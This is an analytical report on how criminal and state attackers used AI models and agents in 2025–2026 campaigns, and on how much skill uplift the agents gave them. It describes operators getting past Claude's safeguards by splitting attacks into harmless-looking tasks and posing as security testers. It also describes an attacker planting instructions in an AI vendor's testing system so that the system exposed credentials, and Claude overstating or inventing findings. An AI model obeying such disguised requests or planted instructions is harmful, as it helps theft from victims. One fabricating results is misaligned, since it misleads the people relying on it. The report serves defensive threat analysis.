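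The question dates back at least to Anthropic's threat report of August 2025. The report describes a seller based in Britain who offered ransomware on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have written the working parts without Claude. Another criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and sometimes demanded more than $500,000 not to publish it. Claude helped decide which files to take and how much to demand.

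AI gave the ransomware seller a new ability, which is a plain case of AI helping an unskilled attacker. The seller's customers gained less, since they could already rent ransomware from others. The data thief did alone what would normally have taken a small crew.

### The FortiGate break-ins

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day, according to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. These devices sit between an organisation's network and the internet. Their owners had left the management pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login factor, so the attacker did not need a software flaw.

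Amazon thinks the attacker was one person or a small group looking for money, with no state backing, and rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker could run standard hacking tools and automate routine tasks, and used AI models from at least two companies for much of the rest. One model wrote software, generated commands and drew up attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates. The attacker asked a second model for help when stuck inside a network. In one case, the attacker gave it the full layout of a victim's internal network, with working passwords, and asked how to reach more machines.

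AWS describes models that planned and wrote code while a person ran the operation. That arrangement is closer to RAND's 2025 trial than to the later rerun with an agent.

The firewalls' stored settings contained passwords and details of the networks behind them, which the attacker used to get inside. At several organisations, the attacker took the complete database of account credentials and then targeted the backup servers. Ransomware crews often target backups so that victims cannot restore their files, but Amazon does not report that the attacker deployed ransomware.

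The attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest methods. In their notes, they recorded patched software, closed ports and flaws that did not apply to the victim's version of a system. They concluded one victim's most important servers were "well-protected". When a network was hard to attack, they left it for an easier one.

The attacker's lack of skill caused some of these failures, and the victims' defences caused others. The attacker could not compile custom attack code, work out why an attempt had failed or improvise when the plan didn't work. Agents can now do much of this, so the same person would probably get further with a late-2026 agent. A better agent would not help with a patched flaw or a closed port unless it found another way in.

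The total of 600 is also hard to interpret without knowing how many devices the attacker tried. If they tried 60,000, for example, they failed on 99 per cent of them, and the 600 successes may reflect how many organisations neglect basic security more than how capable the attacker had become.

Amazon found the campaign because the attacker had left attack plans, victims' data and source code on a server that anyone could open. It shared the technical traces with other companies and says this made the attacker less effective. It does not mention an arrest. The clearest limit on the campaign was ordinary security, which led the attacker to give up on some organisations.

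### A lone activist against European political groups

In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist working alone targeted European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. Anthropic, which labels the activist GTG-50029, tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14.

The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The activist built a scanner to find keys that developers had accidentally published, then spread requests across them so that the traffic blended in with the real owners' traffic. This probably made the campaign harder to stop, because an AI company cannot simply ban an attacker who is using its customers' accounts.

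The activist's software managed several agents, which scouted targets, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models. The activist also used a public framework for automated hacking. Guru and colleagues had expected custom scaffolding to set the most dangerous attackers apart, but by the spring one person could start from a free framework.

At least four of the break-ins used a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, software that runs many websites. The flaw let the activist create an administrator account without a password. Claude helped write and debug the attack code in a single session and set up a test environment for it. By RAND's 2024 scores, this attack was far beyond amateurs, so it is the best evidence from these campaigns that AI gave someone outside the elite tier a specialist's ability. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had said whether the activist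 or Claude found the flaw.

The agents took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform that manages political campaigns. Other victims lost party donor and membership records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some of them from minors. On one website, the activist tampered with the backups so that restoring them would let the activist back in. At a media outlet, the activist planted code that profiled thousands of readers' browsers and used it to hunt for the logins of editorial staff.

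The activist then used Claude to build a search engine and filled it with tens of millions of rows from these thefts and older breaches, including national health numbers. Anyone who found it on the dark web could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement. A count of dollars lost would miss most of this harm, because the people in the database face exposure and possibly harassment rather than ransom demands.

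The activist chose the political targets and what to publish. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity and shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate, but cutting off access to Claude does not remove data already public.

### Data theft by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless the companies pay. Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several groups of users it suspects are affiliates. The groups had separate tools but followed much the same course, from a stolen login to an extortion demand or a sale.

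One French-speaking operator, who made several careless mistakes, collected logins in bulk. The operator used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Those that worked went straight to a Telegram group. Together with a supply of stolen developer tokens, they led to most of the confirmed breaches linked to this operator.

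Another affiliate specialised in breaking into suppliers to reach their customers. It broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of the company's customers. It then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for accounts at over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

The number of tokens taken depended on what the attacker had gained access to as well as how fast the agents worked. The tokens were kept in one store, with about 50 sets for each organisation, so anyone who reached it could take them all. The agents probably saved the most time on the steps before and after the copying, such as understanding an unfamiliar system and sorting the data taken from it.

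Other break-ins were also fast, and one went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The attackers stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. They also reached airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records.

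The operators typically gave an agent a broad goal, such as finding out what a stolen login could open, and let it explore, write scripts and report back until it had finished. Anthropic thinks the operators may very often not have understood the victims' systems themselves, but they knew how to make money from the break-ins. They sold stolen data and access, ran a shop for stolen payment cards and demanded ransoms. One claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the operator had broken into and extorted.

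Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with authorities, industry partners and victims on the response. By then, one attacker had been using an AI key stolen from a victim to attack other organisations for about three weeks.

GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking actor who tried and failed to reach an unreleased Claude model, had broken into hotel booking and financial technology platforms before turning to AI companies. The actor wanted between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for 26 gigabytes stolen from one of those platforms. To get the AI vendor's keys, the actor planted instructions in its automated testing system, which then exposed the credentials it held. The actor reused that method with small changes against other AI companies.

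A person set the scope for each target, and agents scouted it, attacked it and retested whatever they found. The actor also used bots to open verified accounts in bulk at exchanges and marketplaces and store them for later use. Hughes and colleagues had seen almost no talk of using agents for this kind of administrative work by the end of 2025, but at least one experienced criminal was automating it in the following months.

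### Google's six-hour credential theft

The shortest of the campaigns took place in the second quarter of 2026. A suspected financially motivated attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal thousands of credentials belonging to other parties, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in September. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that the attacker planned, built and carried out the theft in less than six hours, using an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of instructions for agents.

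The attacker had prepared the instructions in advance as a playbook. The agents ran the scanning, fixed errors as they came up and kept changing the internet addresses their traffic came from. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) adds that the agents did the troubleshooting and address changes without an operator. Because they worked from the victim's cloud, their traffic came from a legitimate organisation's addresses, which other companies would be less likely to block.

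The attacker supplied the aim and the prompt and chose the playbook. The attacker may also have written the playbook, in which case the six hours would understate the total effort, but may just as well have copied it. Writing a playbook is worthwhile for anyone who plans more than one campaign, because it can be reused.

Many stolen credentials don't lead to break-ins because the passwords are out of date or protected by a second factor, or because the session tokens have expired, as many had in Okta's sample. Someone would still have had to test the thousands of credentials and find a use for them.

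ITPro doesn't mention anything that stopped the campaign. Six hours leaves little time to respond if an alert arrives overnight and no one reads it until morning. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, expects criminals to move towards attacks that are "faster than we can respond to".

### How skilled the attackers were

In the table, signs of experience are things an attacker had done or knew without obvious help from AI.

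| Attacker | Signs of experience | Signs of reliance on AI | Likely tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate attacker | Could run standard hacking tools; went for backup servers | Could not debug attacks or adapt a failed plan | Between an unskilled individual and a criminal crew |
| GTG-50029 | Little information | Claude helped write the attack code and the search engine | Unclear |
| GTG-50014 | Established ways to sell data and extort victims | Often may not have understood the victims' systems | Criminal crew |
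| GTG-50020 | Earlier thefts from hotel booking and financial platforms | Agents attacked websites unsupervised | Criminal crew |
| Google's credential thief | Broke into a cloud system before starting the campaign | A simple prompt and ready-made instructions | Probably a criminal crew |

None of the five is clearly a beginner. The FortiGate attacker comes closest, and that campaign reached many targets but did not get far into them. The two actors with a criminal history got further into their targets, and at least one of them, GTG-50014, took far more data. On this evidence, agents in 2026 mainly let moderately skilled people do more of what they already did. The ShinyHunters affiliates, for example, already knew that a supplier's systems can give access to its customers, and that a company will pay to keep customer data private.

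The activist could be an exception. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" activists into serious threats, but says almost nothing about this activist's background. The search engine came with automated tests and a tidy installation method, which would once have suggested a trained programmer, but a coding agent can produce both on request. An experienced developer with no criminal history or a complete amateur could therefore have left much the same evidence.

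These cases show individuals handling as many victims as a team could have before, but not criminals matching the best state teams against a well-defended target. Anthropic therefore goes further than the evidence allows when it concludes that AI has levelled the playing field and that intent, rather than sophistication, now separates criminals from states. Reports of this kind also leave out people who tried the same thing with the same tools and failed, who may be far more numerous and far less skilled.

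### CrowdStrike's forecast about low-skilled hackers

CrowdStrike's 12-month forecast about low-skilled hackers rests partly on a comparison of four attackers in its October 2026 report. Two had sophisticated scaffolding and two had simple scaffolding, but Geller reports that the second pair still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that the main barrier to scaling up such a campaign is the budget for tokens, the units AI companies use to charge for their models, rather than engineering difficulty.

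If CrowdStrike is right, the advantage that Guru and colleagues saw in custom scaffolding has already shrunk. GTG-50029's use of a public framework, the simple prompt in Google's case and the rerun of RAND's challenges all fit that view.

But simple scaffolding doesn't prove that an attacker is unskilled. An experienced attacker may keep it simple because the model is good enough, and may supply the judgement that the software lacks. Four attackers are also too few to separate the effect of scaffolding from the effects of skill, targets or luck.

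Cost is also a bigger barrier for some attackers than for others. At AISI's median cost for solving Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra, attacking 42 targets would cost about $7,000. A crew that has collected one ransom can easily afford this, while a teenager probably can't without stealing a key. The activist and the ShinyHunters affiliates stole keys, which takes some skill or the right contacts, though the trade in stolen access makes it easier.

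The forecast is more likely to come true as time passes. If the open-weight lag that AISI measured holds, attackers could run an equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra on rented machines by mid-2027, with no company monitoring their requests. A series of cases in which people with no technical or criminal background broke into reasonably well-defended networks would confirm the forecast, but none of the campaigns above is such a case.

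CrowdStrike's 2026 Global Threat Report counted an 89 per cent rise during 2025 in attacks by adversaries who used AI, and concluded that AI had made both less sophisticated attackers and the most advanced ones more effective, according to ASIS International's *Attackers Increasingly Use AI To Target Trust, CrowdStrike Finds*. Part of that rise could come from analysts getting better at recognising AI-written code. In October 2026, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* described a targeted campaign that used an AI-driven framework to take data from financial institutions. Banks are usually harder targets than neglected firewalls, but nobody has identified the attacker, so the case isn't yet evidence of gains at any particular skill level.

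### Old methods, lower costs

These campaigns relied almost entirely on familiar methods. Anthropic lists stolen credentials, unpatched devices at the edge of the network, exposed services and deceptive messages, and says that none of its cases depended on an entirely new technique. Even the activist's WordPress flaw was a new example of a known weakness. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike sees speed as the main change, according to SiliconANGLE's *Agentic AI is compressing attacker intrusion timelines to minutes* (2026).

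People also kept the decisions that mattered most to them, choosing the targets, reviewing what the agents had taken and deciding how to profit from it. Anthropic points out that more autonomy did not necessarily mean more damage, since a person directed every step in several of its most serious cases.

Agents lowered the cost of each attempt. Suppose a hypothetical attacker values their time at $50 an hour. Breaking into a small firm takes 40 hours, works one time in ten and brings in $10,000. The attacker expects to earn $1,000 for $2,000 worth of work, so the firm isn't worth attacking. If agents cut the attacker's time to four hours and cost $100 to run, the attempt costs $300 and brings an expected profit of $700. The firm becomes a target even though its defences and the value of its data haven't changed.

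The same saving is worth far more to a crew that can collect $1 million from a large company. At the same odds, each attempt already brought in $100,000 on average, so lower costs barely change the profit per attempt. But the crew can now make ten attempts in the time one used to take, which raises its expected income from $100,000 to $1 million as long as it can find enough victims and handle the negotiations.

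Both results depend on whether the attacker could turn access into money. The FortiGate attacker had complete credential databases from several organisations, and Amazon reports no payment from any of them. The ShinyHunters affiliates had buyers, a card shop and a reputation that made their threats believable. An agent can copy a database in an afternoon, but a newcomer would still need time to find ways to sell the data and build a reputation.

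## Two state espionage campaigns

State teams could break into an average company before agents arrived, so agents have to help them in some other way. Two espionage campaigns that Anthropic found on its service show how. The company disclosed the first, by a Chinese state-sponsored group, in November 2025, and the second, by a group aligned with Russia, in September 2026.

### GTG-1002 and its thirty targets

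In mid-September 2025, Anthropic's investigators noticed that a group they labelled GTG-1002 was using Claude Code to attack organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The investigators confirmed a handful of break-ins. The opening of CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* counts all 30 targets as breached, which is several times too many.

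The group built a framework that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate Claude agents. A job such as checking whether a login works looks harmless without the context of the rest of the attack. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms doing defensive testing. These tactics got past Claude's safeguards until the sustained activity alerted Anthropic, which spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts and notifying affected organisations.

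| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Entered each target and persuaded Claude that the work was legitimate |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Almost nothing |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Found weaknesses, then wrote and tested attack code | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
| Stolen logins and lateral movement | Collected logins and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the logins and authorised access to sensitive systems |
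| Data theft | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Handover | Kept a written record of every stage | Apparently passed the access to other teams for longer-term spying |

People still decided when to move from scanning to attacking, whether to use stolen logins to go deeper into a network, and which data to take and keep. CyberScoop counted at least four steps at which a person checked Claude's output or sent it back for more work.

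These reviews could be short. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes on it. In another, Claude spent two to six hours emptying a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. At the midpoints of these ranges, the operator worked about 4 or 5 per cent as long as Claude did.

### How much of the work Claude did

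Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work on its own, based on the pace and volume of the activity, which peaked at thousands of requests, several per second. At 90 per cent, one operator could do the work of ten. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the campaign would have taken about ten people without Claude.

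The estimate covers the attacks but not the framework behind them. Klein said that people built the framework, and called this the hardest part of the whole system. As a hypothetical example, suppose the framework took 1,000 hours to build, and each target takes 100 hours by hand or 15 hours of human time with Claude. Thirty targets would take 3,000 hours by hand and 1,450 with Claude, so the group would save about half its labour rather than 85 per cent. At 300 targets it would save more than 80 per cent. A team that plans many operations therefore gains far more from such a framework than a team that plans a few.

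Claude also made the operators' work harder. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting logins that did not work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. According to Anthropic, the operators had to validate every result carefully, which is hard to reconcile with reviews of a few minutes. Either the checking took longer than the examples suggest or the operators let some errors through. An experienced intruder can dismiss a false finding quickly, while a beginner may spend a day on it, so in 2025 this weakness probably hurt unskilled attackers more than a state team. Failed logins can also alert defenders.

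Klein told CyberScoop that the group worked mostly from 9am to 6pm, took weekends off and apparently stopped for a Chinese holiday. That is about 45 of the 168 hours in a week, although Claude could have worked through the night. The group probably left some of the remaining time unused because the agents could go only so far before a person had to read their findings and approve further work.

### The dispute over Anthropic's account

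Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their networks. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing products could already detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. Some readers who commented on *AI as Cyberattacker* (Schneier, 2025) were just as sceptical. Another commenter pointed out that the operation had relied on open-source tools, and asked whether defenders needed its traces as much as they needed to understand its speed and scale.

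Nobody disputes that the tools were ordinary. Anthropic wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source scanners, password crackers and similar programs, and that its custom work went into connecting them. Beaumont concluded that defenders had nothing new to learn. Anthropic concluded that such attacks could spread quickly because anyone could obtain what the group used. Both conclusions are reasonable, but neither suggests that the group could now reach new kinds of targets.

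Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, made a criticism that bears more directly on uplift. She credited Anthropic for coming forward, but wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up and which ones standard tools could have done anyway. Automated scanners mapped networks long before language models existed, so if Claude was mostly starting such scanners, the 80 to 90 per cent includes work that was already automated. Anthropic has not published the failure rates or prompts that would settle this.

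A simple explanation for why the Chinese spies used Claude Code is that it was the best tool available. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that they would choose an American model whose maker watches for misuse, and suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. But the group took care to disguise its requests, which a team seeking attention would not need to do. Chinese groups did turn largely to other models in the following year, as Saade would have expected.

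Anthropic also wrote that less experienced groups could now potentially attack on this scale. Its evidence concerned a group it called well-resourced and professionally coordinated, so in November 2025 this was a prediction. The later cases of the activist and the ShinyHunters affiliates gave it some support.

### GTG-20006 and the war in Ukraine

GTG-20006 used Claude to spy on Ukraine and its supporters. Anthropic linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). Anthropic identified more than 20 targets, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and arms companies. Most were in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, with others in the Middle East, Asia and North Africa.

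The group wrote its own tools: two families of Windows malware, software for breaking into phones, a program that stole passwords from browsers, a phishing platform that imitated government bodies, and a console for managing the accounts it had taken over. AI workflows maintained all of them. Other workflows registered web domains, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. The human operator mostly stepped in to refine the agents' instruction files, though a person still chose each target.

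Several of the thefts were serious:

- The group copied mail from at least eight organisations, among them a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute.
- It exported mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone parts. It also stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart, which revealed the parts list, the suppliers and an unannounced product.
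- It broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels and redirected guests' traffic to its own servers, where it prepared malware for their phones and laptops. It was looking for people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers.
- It linked its own devices to victims' WhatsApp accounts, targeting at least two former senior Ukrainian officials, and turned off read receipts so that the victims would not notice.
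- From a North African government technology authority, it took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on more than half a million companies.

Claude extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of this material. Scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and emptied victims' cloud storage with nobody present, so the group was not limited to office hours as GTG-1002 had been.

Anthropic published technical indicators this time, which addresses Beaumont's main complaint about the earlier case. Martin reported that security experts had largely welcomed the September report, but the report gives no overall figures for how much misuse Anthropic detects.

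### The loop that rebuilt the malware

Much antivirus software relies on signatures, recognisable features of malicious files that a security company has already seen. Once the company finds a new piece of malware, it writes a signature and sends it to every customer. The attacker then has to rewrite the malware, test it and deploy it again. Each round takes the company one analysis and the attacker days or weeks of skilled work. Conti employed testers to check its malware against Defender after every update, and Black Basta needed a year to replace Qakbot.

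GTG-20006 used agents for the whole cycle of keeping its malware undetected. Some monitored whether security products had begun to detect the group's tools. When a product did, other agents repeatedly changed, rebuilt and tested the malware until nothing detected it. They then placed the new version on disposable servers, ready for use.

Suppose defenders take two days to find a tool and send out a signature, and the attacker's programmers take five days to build a replacement. The attacker then has a working tool for two days out of every seven, or 29 per cent of the time. If agents rebuild the tool in two hours, the attacker has one for 48 hours out of every 50, or 96 per cent of the time. The defenders are as fast as before, but their work now barely interrupts the attacker. Anthropic describes this as shifting the burden back onto defenders.

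The group also designed some of its malware to freeze security updates on the victim's machine, so a new signature might never arrive there.

Anthropic says attackers can now change malware faster than defenders can write signatures for it, "at least in theory". It does not report how many times the agents rebuilt a tool or how long each rebuild took, so the loop's speed is much less well documented than its design. The loop also changes what malware looks like more easily than what it has to do. A program that steals browser passwords must at some point read them, and products that watch for such behaviour can catch a version they have never seen. Many of the group's thefts involved no malware on the victim's machine. The group mainly got in by tricking people into approving a genuine sign-in to their cloud email, which signatures do not prevent.

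A ransomware crew would want the same loop and could probably build one with a similar agent. The loop is especially valuable to a state team because spies want to stay in a network for months, and any detection could end the operation.

### State campaigns since September 2026

By autumn 2026, state teams no longer had to build their own framework, as GTG-1002 had done. ARTEX, which an unidentified attacker used against South Korean banks, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub earlier that year as a free security-testing tool. It coordinates a team of agents and works with any AI model. Its developer, a Chinese security engineer, condemned the misuse in October and stopped releasing it publicly, but that didn't affect the copies people already had.

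Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) blames a Chinese state group, Storm-0940, for an attack on ConnectWise, a company that makes software for managing other companies' computers. The attackers used stolen credentials for ConnectWise's backup service to reach customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. Greig's *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (2026) reports that in several cases the group went from picking a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Most of its attempts failed, but it got lasting privileged access at many organisations.

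Some of this activity was fast but unsophisticated, and a simple script could have done it. It included 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, and nearly 98 per cent of the responses came from accounts that had already locked.

Another Chinese group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days from 17 October, according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) and Zorz's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). Its targets included foreign ministries on several continents and American defence and semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had been active inside nine organisations. The agents issued more than 1,500 commands an hour, over 37 times a human pace, according to bangkokbiznews' *CrowdStrike อ้างแฮกเกอร์จีน ใช้ AI ‘โจมตี 200 องค์กรทั่วโลก’* (2026). An operator gave them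 instructions in Chinese at decision points.

One of those interventions shows what a state team can add to a public tool. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agents a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory, which contained keys that nobody seems to have changed since. The agents used the keys to pose as an administrator and read mailboxes. They then got into the internal network with the help of another key, which the operator said came from a May 2024 leak. A newcomer with the same software would not have had the directory or the leaked key. Intelligence services have collected such material for years, often without enough staff to try it all, and agents make it useful again.

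In November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had misused the framework, including the Chinese group Salt Typhoon and two that Microsoft's naming scheme marks as North Korean. It concluded that the groups had used ARTEX to speed up existing work such as reconnaissance and attacks on logins.

On 4 December, The New York Times reported that hackers linked to China had probably used ARTEX to break into CIA and FBI systems. American officials were quite confident about the link to China, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). The systems were an unclassified CIA one for analysing public information and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country rely on. Reuters could not verify the report, according to its story in The Jerusalem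 Post, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026) quotes an Atlantic Council fellow as saying that China's hackers are "often some of the first" to use new tools. Officials and specialists also thought that AI was strengthening both low-level criminals and intelligence agencies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China-linked Hackers Likely Breached US Agencies like FBI and CIA, Using AI* (2026).

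### More operations or harder ones

Agents can increase a state team's scale by letting the same number of people run more operations. They raise its ceiling only if they let it carry out an operation that it could not have managed before with any number of its own staff.

The gain in these campaigns is almost entirely in scale. GTG-1002's framework replaced the work of ten people, which is a small number for an institution that can put 100 people on one operation for a year, as RAND assumes for the OC4 level. But if those 100 people used to work in teams of ten, they could run ten campaigns at once, and if each of them can now run a campaign alone, they could run 100. Other bottlenecks would appear well before that, since someone has to use the access and read what the agents steal. Claude eased the second problem by sorting the data GTG-1002 stole by intelligence value.

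Midnight Blizzard was dangerous without AI. Western governments also blame the SVR for compromising the American software company SolarWinds in 2020, which let spies into several US government departments. GTG-20006's thefts were less ambitious. It worked on the drone software quickly, but a state service could have found engineers to do the same work.

KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike reached a similar view of Vapor Panda, which it thought had probably adopted ARTEX to gain more access in less time and not for a new mission. The group had nine confirmed intrusions out of more than 200 targets, or less than one in twenty, although CrowdStrike may have missed some and the group may have barely tried at many of the others. This low success rate also fits CrowdStrike's view, since Vapor Panda would probably have broken into more of its targets if agents had given it a new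 level of skill.

Greater scale still weakens the protection that Irregular calls attacker scarcity, which may have been the only thing keeping spies away from a hotel Wi-Fi company or a supplier of drone parts.

When time is short, working at greater scale can let attackers do things they otherwise could not. Suppose a stolen supplier login opens the systems of 200 customers, and the supplier will shut it off after six hours. If a person needs two hours for each customer, 20 operators can reach 60 of them. Reaching all 200 would take 67 operators, all available at once. A large intelligence service might employ that many, but it could not keep them waiting for such a chance. With agents, a few people could attempt it whenever a login turned up. Storm-0940 faced a real deadline like this, since ConnectWise suspended several services within days of the warnings. GTG-20006's loop also depends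 on timing, because a team that can rebuild a tool before defenders finish distributing the signature can keep spying on targets that would once have shut the team out.

AI agents would most clearly extend what the best attackers can do by giving them a large supply of unknown software flaws. RAND's experts thought only the very best institutions could count on such a supply. Chinese-speaking operators labelled GTG-10007 have used Claude to look for these flaws.

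### State operations that no AI company can see

| Campaign | Targets | Known successes | AI model | How outsiders learned the details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | About 30 | A handful | Claude | Anthropic's monitoring |
| GTG-20006 | More than 20 | Mail from at least eight organisations, and other thefts | Claude | Anthropic's monitoring |
| Storm-0940 | Hundreds | "Many organizations", though most attempts failed | Not named | Microsoft's investigation of the break-ins |
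| Vapor Panda | More than 200 | Nine confirmed | Mostly DeepSeek | The attackers' own server exposed agent transcripts |

Anthropic could watch GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 only because both groups used its service. When an intelligence service runs a model on its own machines, investigators have to rely on what they find on victims' networks, unless the attackers make a mistake. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), CrowdStrike could read Vapor Panda's transcripts because the group's control server intermittently exposed them. If the group had been more careful, CrowdStrike would have seen fast intrusions but had to guess how they were carried out.

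The known cases therefore lean towards teams that were careless or willing to use a foreign company's model. They also lean towards large campaigns, since attacking 200 targets gives defenders many chances to notice something. The best evidence that agents extend what elite attackers can do would be an intelligence service using them for a single patient operation against a very well-defended target. That kind of case is the least likely to become public, so the absence of known examples is weak evidence that agents don't help in this way.

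State teams may also be able to get better models than anyone else outside the AI companies. Anthropic found no hacking with its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos class, in the cases it disclosed in September. But the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post also summarised a Financial Times report that security at the leading American AI companies is at or just below the third of RAND's five levels. Reuters could not verify that report either. A company at the third level should be able to keep out criminal syndicates but not state teams. A state team that stole a leading model could run it without safeguards or logs, at a scale limited only by its own computers. Few criminal groups could steal one, and a beginner could not.

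## AI in the search for unknown software flaws

Few attackers have ever found a zero-day, and RAND's experts thought amateurs had almost no chance of doing so. Attackers without the skill needed enough money to pay someone who had it, so using a zero-day was a fair sign that an attacker was in or near the elite tier. AI could widen the elite's lead if the best teams use it to find more flaws or ones that are harder to find. It could also let people without the skill find zero-days themselves.

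Finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit for it are separate skills, and a zero-day attack requires both. The exploit has to use the flaw to gain something, such as control of the machine. This step often fails because modern systems have protections that stop many flaws from doing more than crashing a program. Vendors sometimes leave a flaw unfixed for years because nobody has shown that it can do harm.

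### GTG-10007 and its two students

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, that it labels GTG-10007. Two were undergraduates in a university's school of computer and communication engineering. The group used Claude to run what Anthropic calls an exploit foundry, in which agents looked for flaws in products around the clock, even while the operators were away, and tested their ideas on the group's own copies.

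In one month, one set of agents found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network appliances, the devices that connect and guard a company's network. The group also spent a long time on a major security product that companies install to detect intruders, and found several previously unknown flaws, which it confirmed in its lab.

Anthropic does not say how many of the dozen were real. Claude had invented findings for GTG-1002 a year earlier, so some of these were probably false too. If one in four were real, the group would still have had three new flaws from a month's work on one type of product. Google counted an average of 11 zero-days a month used by all known attackers combined in 2026. The figures are not strictly comparable, since attackers also hold flaws they never use or are never caught using, but three a month would be remarkable for a few people.

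The students already had some experience. One had been an intern at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Their team ran several projects at once with shared tools. On RAND's scale, their own skill probably put them at OC2, the level of a capable professional, or at the bottom of OC3. RAND's experts gave an OC2 operation a 20 to 40 per cent chance of finding and using one zero-day, and at most a 20 per cent chance of drawing on a large supply. The group collected foreign military and policy documents of the sort that intelligence services want, so it may also have had a state customer. Such a customer would have given it more resources without making its members more skilled.

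The case is therefore good evidence that AI gives trained people outside the elite an ability that had mostly belonged to the elite, but weaker evidence that they benefited from it. The group targeted about fifty organisations. It took students' personal data from an education technology company, reached the live systems of a retailer and copied citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. It also tried to break into government networks through the same makes of appliance that its agents had studied. Anthropic doesn't report that any of these attempts succeeded, and it traces some of the group's access to weak or stolen passwords.

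GTG-10007 did all this with models that anyone could buy, not with Anthropic's strongest ones.

### The first criminal zero-day linked to AI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported finding, for the first time, an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. Several prominent criminal groups had planned a mass attack together. One of their scripts used a previously unknown flaw in a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool to bypass two-factor authentication. Google told the vendor, which issued a fix. Google thinks it may have prevented the attack.

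Google is highly confident that a model helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it, though it doesn't think the model was its own Gemini. Much of the evidence comes from the style of the script, which had many explanatory notes, a tidy, textbook layout and a made-up severity score. These are strong signs that a model wrote the script, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code.

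Google also cites the type of flaw as evidence that AI was involved. The developer had written an exception into the program that contradicted its own login rule. Conventional scanning tools tend to miss this kind of error because they mainly look for crashes and mishandled data, while a language model can read the code and notice the contradiction. A careful human reader could notice it too, so the evidence that AI found the flaw is weaker than the evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

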